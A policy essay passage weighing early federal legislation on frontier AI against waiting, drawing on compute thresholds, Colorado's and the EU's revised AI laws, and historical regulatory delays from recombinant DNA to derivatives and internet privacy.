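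A computing threshold written into law early can later miss dangerous models and cover ordinary ones. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when probably no developer had used that much computing to train a model. If, for example, a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a developer could produce it with 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, well below the threshold, and with 1.5 × 10²⁴ after four. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost $24 million after four years, and companies far behind the frontier might cross the threshold with ordinary models.

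Some abilities also come from computing done after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. For example, a developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem or run thousands of copies together.

The bill deals better with covering too much than with covering too little. Its revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies from the audits, and the Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and its Commission can change the figure or designate a model that falls below it.

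The worry that rules will target the wrong models is a good objection to writing a fixed computing threshold into a statute. It is a weaker objection to the law as a whole, because computing power is still an inexpensive way to identify which developers deserve a closer look. A mistake also does less harm when the duty is light. A reporting rule that covers a harmless model makes its developer write an unnecessary report, while an early ban on the same model would deprive the public of the product.

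### Compliance costs

Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose audits, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in spending over 36 months spends about $333 million a year, so compliance would take 3 percent of its spending. A developer spending ten times as much would spend 0.3 percent on compliance, not counting the extra duties that apply at that size.

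This advantage is real, but it starts only at a size that few would call small. A startup that builds products on another company's model would have no obligations under the bill. A small developer that trained its own model above the compute threshold would have to submit reports but would not need an audit.

The International Center for Law & Economics cites an estimate that French labor rules acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.4 percent. Those rules apply once a company has 50 employees, which gives companies a reason to stay below that size. But a frontier developer seems unlikely to give up a billion-dollar project to avoid an audit. The Center's argument about the states is stronger, because a national company may have to satisfy the strictest requirement of every state at once. The Center also cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy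 law costs the economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. If that is even roughly right, it supports passing one federal law soon.

### Laws that Congress does not fix

An early mistake does more harm if Congress leaves it in place. In 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which let investigators obtain emails stored for more than 180 days without a warrant. Few people then kept messages on a server that long. In 2016, when almost everyone did, the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate.

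A frontier AI law could become outdated in the same way. An amendment must pass the same committees and meet the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate as a new bill, and legislators who have voted for an AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject.

But inertia also weakens the case for waiting. If Congress is too slow to correct a law, it may also be too slow to pass one when the evidence improves. In the worked example above, this would lower r, which makes early action more attractive. Anyone who opposes early rules because of inertia would have to explain why Congress could pass a contested new statute in 2028 but could not amend an old one.

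Learning periods can also outlast their original purpose. By Thierer's own account, Congress made the 1998 limits on internet taxes permanent in 2016, and the 2004 spaceflight provision runs until 2028. A temporary ban on AI rules might also be hard to end, especially once companies had planned around it.

### The China argument

Thierer warned in April 2025 that China was rapidly catching up with the United States. The argument that American rules would help it do so has three premises:

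1. Rules slow American laboratories.
2. A slower laboratory loses the lead to a Chinese one.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risk the rules would reduce.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the rule. California's SB 53 has applied to the leading American developers since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress still roughly doubled. The company might have moved faster without these laws, but any slowdown was small compared with whatever was speeding it up. The absence of a federal AI statute did not protect Anthropic from disruption either. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that forced the company to withdraw Fable 5.

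A stricter law could cause a much longer delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could stop a company's model for 135 days. Its American competitors could continue, so the country would lose less time than the company. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop the company and its American competitors alike.

The size of the lead matters for the second premise. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If a law slowed American laboratories' progress by 2 percent, they would lose about a week a year, and a seven-month lead would last 29 years. At 10 percent it would last just under six years. A six-month national halt would use up nearly all of that lead.

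This arithmetic holds only if Chinese laboratories keep their pace when American ones slow down. They might slow down too if they depend on studying or copying American models. On the other hand, comparing released models can miss progress that either side keeps secret, and an average lead is a poor guide to how quickly one breakthrough could close the gap.

China regulates its own AI companies. Since August 2023 it has imposed content rules on generative AI services offered to the public, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules on labeling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. An amended cybersecurity law took effect in January 2026, with a provision that combines support for AI research with ethical standards and stronger risk monitoring.

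China's rules show that a government can regulate AI and still try to win a technological race. But they are a poor comparison for the FRONTIER Act, because the 2023 measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, while the American bill would cover internal use. An opponent can fairly say that China mostly regulates what its citizens see and burdens research less.

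The third premise compares two harms. Suppose a law raised the chance of China taking the lead by one percentage point and lowered the chance of a catastrophe by half a point. The law would be worth passing only if the catastrophe were more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Most people would say human extinction is that bad, but they might not say so of a cyberattack that only just met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison also changes if a Chinese lead would make a catastrophe more likely, for instance because Chinese developers took fewer precautions.

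Even if all three premises hold, they do not show that Congress should wait. A rule that ends the United States' lead in 2027 could also end it in 2029, and would be more likely to if the gap had narrowed. Delay helps only if the next two years are unusually important to the race. Anyone who thinks they are because AI is about to become decisive has already accepted the first premise of the case for urgency, which is that dangerous capabilities may arrive soon.

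### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact every year and run a risk-management program. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

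Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but after attempts to rewrite it failed, legislators delayed it to June 30 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). In October 2025 Governor Polis set up a working group, and the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word (Mondaq, *Colorado Hits Reset On AI Regulation*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI had meanwhile sued to block the original law, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcing it.

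Sponsors introduced the replacement on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, people can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review it.

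PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) approves of the change to Colorado's AI law on the grounds that the state now focuses on outcomes instead of the technology itself. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new law exempts many industries and gives people no right to sue. It also notes that the Trump administration had made the original law a prime target.

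Colorado shows that a legislature can correct an early law quickly once the main parties agree. But because the original law never took effect, legislators had no record of whether its assessments reduced discrimination. They changed it in response to complaints, a lawsuit and political pressure. The approaching deadline probably helped produce an agreement, since earlier attempts at reform had failed. In the meantime, companies spent money preparing for duties that never applied, and residents went more than two and a half years without the protection legislators had promised.

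### The European Union's revisions

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal assigned each system to a risk category by its intended use. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* called this approach "a poor fit for foundation models", the general-purpose models behind chatbots, because a customer can adapt one such model to many uses.

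In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that added separate rules for general-purpose systems, according to its publication *Artificial intelligence act*. The final law kept rules of this kind. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see them as a move from reactive to proactive governance, but question whether officials can enforce the Act and whether it will keep up with the technology.

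If the EU had rushed its first draft of the AI Act into law in 2022, the law would not have covered the models that now matter most for extreme risk. That is good evidence for taking time over a text, but weaker evidence for waiting to learn more, because critics had identified the gap early. In Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, a contributor from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk, recalls that the institute and others raised the problem in August 2021. On this account, ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore. Legislators also already had a draft under negotiation to which they could add the new rules.

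The second revision, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, came after the Act was law. It took effect on July 27, 2026, days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It delayed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, National Law Review reports. Systems built into products such as medical devices and toys have until August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

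This delay can have permanent effects. Under a transitional rule, the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its developer significantly changes the design after the duties begin. Products released during the extra sixteen months may therefore escape the Act unless their designs change significantly.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU postponed a badly designed law without correcting it. The Omnibus delayed rules on many ordinary uses of AI, but it did not postpone the rules closest to extreme risk, which are the duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to fine their developers. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

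### What these cases imply for a frontier law

Differences between rules on ordinary uses of AI and a frontier statute make the comparison less discouraging. Colorado's law would have applied to employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals across the state, most of which had never assessed an AI system. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would fall on a few companies that build the technology and already employ safety researchers. Civil rights law still applied after Colorado removed its rules on discrimination, but no comparable body of law covers loss of control of a frontier model. SB 53 is a closer comparison, and its duties began on schedule, although that is easier for a law that requires little.

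A federal law would also be harder to correct. Colorado's governor wanted the change, and nearly every legislator voted for it. Congress would need 60 senators and a president willing to sign, so it should rely less on quick repairs than a state legislature can.

The vaguer parts of the FRONTIER Act resemble the provisions that failed elsewhere. Colorado replaced "reasonable care" with more specific duties, while the FRONTIER Act would have outside assessors judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, though there is no agreed way to do this. The EU's timetable slipped because the standards were not ready, and legislators had to vote for a delay and set new dates. Under the FRONTIER Act, continuing assessments have to wait for a licensed assessor, so a shortage of qualified organizations would postpone the duty without a vote for as long as the shortage lasted.

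## What happened when Congress waited on earlier technologies

Congress has put off regulating new technologies before, and both sides of the AI dispute cite the results. Waiting to regulate gene splicing and private spaceflight did little visible harm, but waiting to regulate financial derivatives left the country more exposed to a crisis. Congress is still putting off internet privacy legislation after more than two decades.

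### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. They often put this "recombinant" DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared they might create a new epidemic disease. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended containment measures based on each experiment's presumed risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

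The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound scientists who took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Accounts differ on whether private companies complied voluntarily. Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that most did. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled them to comply. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that officials turned to those agencies' existing powers when NIH released its revised guidelines in December 1978. Before then, compliance was probably mostly voluntary.

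In early 1977 a federal statute on recombinant DNA research looked likely. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that some law would eventually control the research, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could cover every laboratory in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to halting all the research pending a risk assessment. Many researchers also wanted a national law at first, because Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other towns had begun writing their own rules.

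They changed their minds when they read the leading Senate bill, sponsored by Edward Kennedy. It would have created an 11-member commission to license laboratories, with six seats for people who were not biologists. In *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Fields describes a campaign by scientific societies and university lobbyists to postpone the bill. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, argued that four years of experiments had given no sign that gene splicing made bacteria more dangerous. He also objected to the bureaucracy and to the influence of laypeople.

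The evidence had changed. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for tighter restrictions in 1974, wrote to NIH in April 1977 with reasons for loosening them. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Kennedy withdrew his support that September. But the Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reports that junior faculty risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research. One associate professor said she had dropped out of the controversy because of the pressure. The scientists' confidence proved justified, but they may have seemed more united than they were because some kept quiet.

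A House bill cleared committee in 1978. By then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, members were also fighting over preemption. House sponsors wanted a strong federal override, while Kennedy defended stricter local rules. Neither chamber voted on a bill before the 95th Congress ended.

NIH meanwhile relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines as the evidence improved. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that about 80 percent of all studies used. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic disease.

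If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, scientists might have spent years asking it to remove them. But even the NIH guidelines that set those levels were hard to change. Fredrickson says they clearly needed revision within six months, yet NIH had included no procedure for revising them, and the new version took effect only in January 1979. Some of the proposed laws would have been more adaptable. A House subcommittee's bill would have let the health secretary modify the standards as needed, and a draft bill from Fredrickson's staff would have been temporary.

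The delay went well mainly because the danger turned out to be small. The guidelines never had to contain a microbe that could start an epidemic, so their success is weak evidence that voluntary compliance would have been enough if one had existed.

### Commercial spaceflight

In 2004 Congress expected companies to begin carrying paying passengers into space soon. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most rules for the safety of the people on board until there had been enough flights to learn what rules were needed. Congress set this period at eight years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*. Thierer cites this as the precedent for a learning period on AI.

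Passenger flights began much later than Congress had expected. The industry kept arguing that it had too little experience to guide regulation, as the trade publication SpaceNews recounts, and Congress extended the ban on such regulation at least seven times.

| When Congress acted | New end of the learning period |
|---|---|
| 2004 (original law) | 2012 |
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
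| September 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
| December 2023 | March 9, 2024 |
| Early 2024 | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

Most of these extensions were short provisions in larger bills, including a stopgap spending bill and the annual defense authorization. The current period ends during the 120th Congress, which can extend it again.

The ban has an exception that lets the FAA write a rule in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that came close to causing either. Only one accident has met this condition, the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed one crew member and injured another. The FAA issued no new rules afterward, and the federal investigators had not recommended any.

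The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 licensed or permitted commercial missions with people on board by May 2025, none of which killed a passenger or a member of the public. The record is too short to prove much. Thirty-six of the missions were suborbital, and the other 15 went into orbit, all without a catastrophic failure. Even if 18 percent of orbital missions ended in disaster, 15 in a row would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

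Congress also left some protections in place. The FAA still licensed launches to protect people on the ground, and it set basic medical and training requirements. Companies had to tell passengers in writing that the government had not certified the vehicle. NASA, which buys flights for its own astronauts, required designs whose estimated risk of losing the crew was no more than 1 in 270. The risk that Congress left mostly unregulated therefore fell on a small number of people who had knowingly accepted it.

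The learning period has a weaker record of promoting learning. Congress hoped companies would develop shared safety standards during this period, but an industry advisory committee described their use of published standards as "minimal". In a 2023 study for the FAA, the RAND Corporation found no sign that the ban itself had helped develop standards or prepare anyone for regulation. The FAA suspected that the lack of rules had given companies less reason to agree on standards.

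By 2023 the FAA considered itself and the industry ready, and RAND recommended letting the ban expire. The advisory committee replied that the industry would be ready only when flights were routine, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the technology in an immature form. The FAA had published indicators of readiness, but RAND objected that they set no targets, so each side could interpret the same record differently. The FAA also expected a rule to take about five years from April 2023, when it set up an advisory group to help write one.

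### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond. Banks trade some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". By the mid-1990s several large losses had drawn attention to the private market. Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994 after losing about $1.6 billion on leveraged investments that included derivatives. Earlier that year the General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, had warned that the sudden failure of a large dealer could endanger other firms and the financial system.

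In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper asking whether the private derivatives market needed new rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected the same day. They had a serious legal concern that if the CFTC treated these contracts as futures, courts might find many existing ones unenforceable because they had not been traded on an exchange. They also believed that banks and large investors could look after themselves.

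In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 firms, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. The following month Congress passed a spending bill that barred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission from issuing new rules on the private derivatives market until the end of March 1999.

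The near-collapse was just the kind of warning that some opponents of early AI legislation expect to receive. It was large, public and directly relevant, and it came weeks before the vote, but Congress still restrained the regulator.

In December 2000, during a lame-duck session, Congress attached the Commodity Futures Modernization Act to a spending bill. The Act excluded most private derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from regulation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to these contracts. Bank supervisors still oversaw the banks, but no agency was responsible for the market as a whole.

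The market grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $670 trillion in June 2008, again measured by the sums the contracts referred to rather than by potential losses. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on huge amounts of mortgage debt. These contracts pay the buyer if a bond or loan defaults, and AIG had not set aside enough money to cover them. When the mortgages went bad, its trading partners demanded collateral it could not provide, and in September 2008 the government rescued it. Federal commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion, which the government later recovered.

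The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, required traders to report these contracts and to settle many of them through clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect money in advance to cover possible losses. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, almost 15 years after Born's paper.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the crash, concluded in 2011 that the 2000 law had been a key turning point on the way to it. Four of the commission's ten members dissented. The skeptics are right that reckless mortgage lending would have caused heavy losses under any derivatives rules. Born's agency might also have missed credit default swaps, because she had only asked questions and the swaps were a small market at the time. The stronger criticism is that Congress took away the power to respond as the market changed.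 If Congress had done nothing in 1998 and 2000, the CFTC could have kept studying the market and might have acted later.

### Internet privacy and the social media argument

In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress that a law on online privacy was not yet appropriate because companies were beginning to regulate themselves. Ten months later it reversed its position by a vote of three to two, after its survey of commercial websites found that only about 20 percent of those that collected personal information followed, even partly, its four basic principles of notice, choice, access and security. In 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, returned to the earlier position, saying it was too soon to write a workable law, and promised more enforcement.

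Congress had already passed separate privacy laws for children under 13, health records and financial records. For other personal data, the FTC relied mainly on its power to punish unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that made few promises about privacy faced little risk of enforcement. States filled more of the gap over time. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and about twenty states now have one.

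For roughly the last decade, the main obstacle to a general federal privacy law has been disagreement about what it should contain. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. Members disagreed about whether people should be able to sue companies and whether federal law should override state law. California's leaders objected that the bill would weaken protections their residents already had. A successor bill failed in 2024 before the full committee could vote on it. In 2000 there was no broad state privacy law for Congress to override, so waiting added a powerful group of opponents.

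Many members now see this history as a reason not to wait on AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, who later sponsored the AI testing bill with Hawley, said Congress had missed its chance to act on social media and should not do the same with AI. The comparison is popular in both parties because their voters worry about what social media has done to children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never passed it.

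The comparison is weaker than it sounds as an argument about harm. Facebook did not exist until 2004, so a privacy law passed in 2000 would have been written for a different internet. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, and privacy rules would have addressed only part of that problem. Europe has had general data protection law since 1995 and much stricter rules since 2018. Europeans gained rights over their data, but they use mostly the same platforms as Americans and have many of the same complaints about them.

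The history is better evidence about Congress. A privacy bill with almost unanimous support in committee did not get a vote in either chamber, even though both parties said they wanted a law. In the worked example, *r* was the chance that a later Congress would act on good evidence. Anyone who sets *r* close to 100 percent for AI should explain why they expect Congress to do better on AI than it has on privacy.

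### How often early warnings are wrong

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm and concluded that only four were. They were testing a claim often made by opponents of early rules, that governments waste money on dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

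They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few publications. They counted a case as a real false alarm if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the activity had not posed that risk.

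About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks. A federal program found, for example, that acid rain, which critics had dismissed, damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the rest, no government had acted on the alarm, the activity posed some other danger, or the remedy created a new one. The four false alarms were swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. Their costs were mainly economic, but the response to swine flu also caused some deaths.

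Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5 percent, were false alarms, but this share does not measure how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary, because the list contains only cases that critics had singled out. The definition also lowers the count of false alarms by excluding disputed cases. Mobile phones were in the undecided group, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer. Among only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, the share of false alarms is about 12 percent. Hansen and Tickner still make a good case that critics often call a regulation unnecessary before the evidence supports that claim.

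The rest of the *Late lessons* volume has the opposite selection problem. Most of its chapters describe hazards, such as leaded petrol and tobacco smoke, where governments ignored warnings that proved correct. The editors chose the topics with an advisory board and outside scientists, and asked people who had already studied each hazard to write about it. This is a sensible way to learn how warnings get ignored, but not how often warnings are right. If scientists issued 1,000 warnings and 50 were correct, a book about 20 of those 50 would leave out all 950 that were wrong.

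The editors had noticed part of the problem. While preparing the first volume, published in 2001, they asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they considered suitable. The 2013 chapter was meant to fill that gap.

The four American delays have the same weakness, since people remember them for ending in a crisis or for being useful in later arguments. Two of the four went badly, but this does not mean half of all delays do. With so few cases, it is also easy to find some difference between the successes and the failures and call it the cause.

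### What separated the better delays from the worse ones

Three differences are still worth comparing with frontier AI, because there are good reasons to think each would matter.

| Delay | Rules in the meantime | How harm would appear | Opposition to a later law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH guidelines for federally funded work | Perhaps suddenly, but experiments could test the risk first | Few companies, but well-organized scientists |
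| Commercial spaceflight | Launch licenses; written warnings to passengers | In public accidents, mostly affecting people on board | A handful of companies, which won repeated extensions |
| Derivatives | Bank supervision, but little power over the market itself | Out of sight, then all at once | Powerful banks from the start |
| Internet privacy | Penalties for deception; laws for some kinds of data; later, state laws | Slowly, and often unseen by the people affected | A young industry that became very powerful |

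NIH's interim rules worked partly because a scientist who broke them could lose federal funding. Frontier developers pay for their own training runs, so no federal agency can enforce rules on them in the same way. State laws, European laws and the companies' own policies do cover some of what a federal statute would. Frontier AI therefore has stronger interim safeguards than derivatives had after 2000, but weaker ones than federally funded gene splicing had in 1977.

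Congress has time to respond when harm is slow and visible. Some harms from AI are like this, but the most severe might not be. OpenAI took days to notice even the attack on Hugging Face. In 1977 biologists could reassure Congress with experiments on one well-known strain of bacteria, but AI researchers have to keep testing new models with methods they do not fully trust. Unlike spacecraft passengers, people outside the AI companies have not agreed to bear the risk.

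Privacy complicates this second condition. Privacy harms built up slowly enough to leave Congress plenty of time, but they never produced an emergency that forced members to settle their differences. The derivatives crisis did force them to, but only after the damage was done. A later Congress is most likely to act in time if the early harm is bad enough to get its attention but small enough to recover from, and nobody can ensure that AI causes that kind of harm first.

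The industry's strength is harder to judge. Spaceflight companies won extensions while they were few and small, so an industry's size does not determine whether it can block a law. They were united, and few voters cared about the subject. AI companies are much richer but disagree more. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a network of political committees in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict rules. Many voters also care about AI. The companies could probably block some bills already, and if they keep growing and come to agree, a later Congress will find them harder to regulate. They might still accept a federal law that replaced differing state rules, as many biologists were ready to do in the spring of 1977 until they saw what the Senate bill contained.

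## Whether chances to legislate close, and the autumn of 2026

A member of Congress who waits assumes that she will get another chance to legislate, but supporters of early legislation often reply that she may not. In their view, Congress can pass a contested law only during a legislative window, a limited period when public attention, a ready proposal and political conditions make passage possible. If the 2026 window was going to close for years, Congress had to choose between an imperfect law that year and possibly no law when the country needed one.

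### How political scientists explain legislative windows

The idea comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who conducted 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that run largely independently of one another:

- *Problems.* A crash, a new statistic or complaints from voters persuade officials that something needs their attention.
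- *Proposals.* Specialists in agencies, universities, companies and lobby groups work out solutions, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- *Politics.* Elections, shifts in the public mood and campaigns by organized interests change what a majority will vote for.

A window to legislate opens when a new problem or a political change lets specialists promote a proposal they have already prepared. It can close because the event that opened it leaves the news, people in office change, or nobody has a workable proposal. It can also close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, so passing a weak law may end the chance to pass a stronger one.

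Some chances to legislate come on a schedule, such as the yearly defense authorization or the start of a new Congress. A sponsor who misses one defense bill can plan for the next, about twelve months later. A disaster or scandal creates a chance without notice, and nobody knows when another will come.

Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied the unscheduled kind in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that such events do more to change policy when organized groups are ready to use them. Before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had argued about oil spill liability for about 14 years, largely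 because members disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws, a question that has also divided Congress over AI. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill and left the state laws in force.

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would require and then loses interest, usually before the problem is solved. He expected this when most people do not suffer from the problem directly, when its causes also benefit many people, and when the subject stops being exciting. Extreme AI risk meets the first two conditions. Downs added that the agencies and programs created at the height of concern usually outlast it, which is a reason to set up permanent ones during a brief period of alarm.

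But fading interest does not always stop legislation. When Downs wrote about the environment, he thought concern about it had already begun to decline, though more slowly than concern about most subjects. Congress passed the Clean Water Act later that year, the Endangered Species Act in 1973 and the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976.

### OpenAI's argument for acting before Congress adjourned

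Applied to AI, the window argument has four premises:

1. Attention to extreme AI risk is unusually high now.
2. It will fade before Congress gets another good chance.
3. A proposal is ready.
4. An imperfect law is better than none.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI published the clearest statement of the argument for acting now. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026). He asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He conceded that no first step would be perfect but considered waiting too long the greater risk.

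Lehane defends the last premise and supports the third by mentioning several serious proposals that were taking shape in Congress, but he offers almost nothing for the second. His window closes for a technological reason, when "AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them", whereas Kingdon's closes for political reasons. If Lehane is right, a law passed in 2028 could come too late even if voters stayed alarmed. If the only problem is fading attention, such a law would still work, but Congress might never pass it. In the worked example, Lehane's claim raises *q*, the chance that a real risk strikes first, and Kingdon's lowers *r*, the chance that a later Congress acts.

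OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome. A national framework could spare it from complying with many different state laws, and Lehane argues that strong safeguards would encourage people to adopt AI, which OpenAI sells. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed sensible rules but at times privately warned against measures they considered too burdensome. Lehane named no federal bill that OpenAI would support, so his call for action committed the company to very little.

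He did make some specific commitments at state level, endorsing four California bills that had passed the legislature, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He also wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted. The federal duties he proposed would also apply to OpenAI, as one of a handful of frontier laboratories. His self-interest is a reason to judge each bill without relying much on the company's approval, though it does not make his argument wrong.

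In the worked example, an early law that does much less than a later one can still be the better choice if the later Congress is unlikely to act. But an imperfect law could also be worse than none. The Senate draft under negotiation in mid-September would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress had weakened the federal duties to win votes and kept the override, the country could have ended up with less protection than it already had.

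### What happened with a law passed in alarm

A common objection to acting on a brief chance to legislate is that frightened legislators vote for whatever bill is in front of them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed how American public companies audit their accounts, is a good test of this objection because researchers have had two decades to study it.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill the following April, and a Senate committee approved a stricter one on June 18. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by about $3.8 billion. Congress passed a law close to the Senate version on July 25, with three votes against in the House and none in the Senate.

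Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, called the result "quack corporate governance" in a 2005 article. She argued that most existing research gave little reason to expect several of the rules Congress adopted to help, such as a ban on auditors selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit. Many of the ideas were years old, and their supporters had used the scandals to get them enacted. This fits Kingdon's account of how a window works, and it can bring in bad ideas as easily as good ones.

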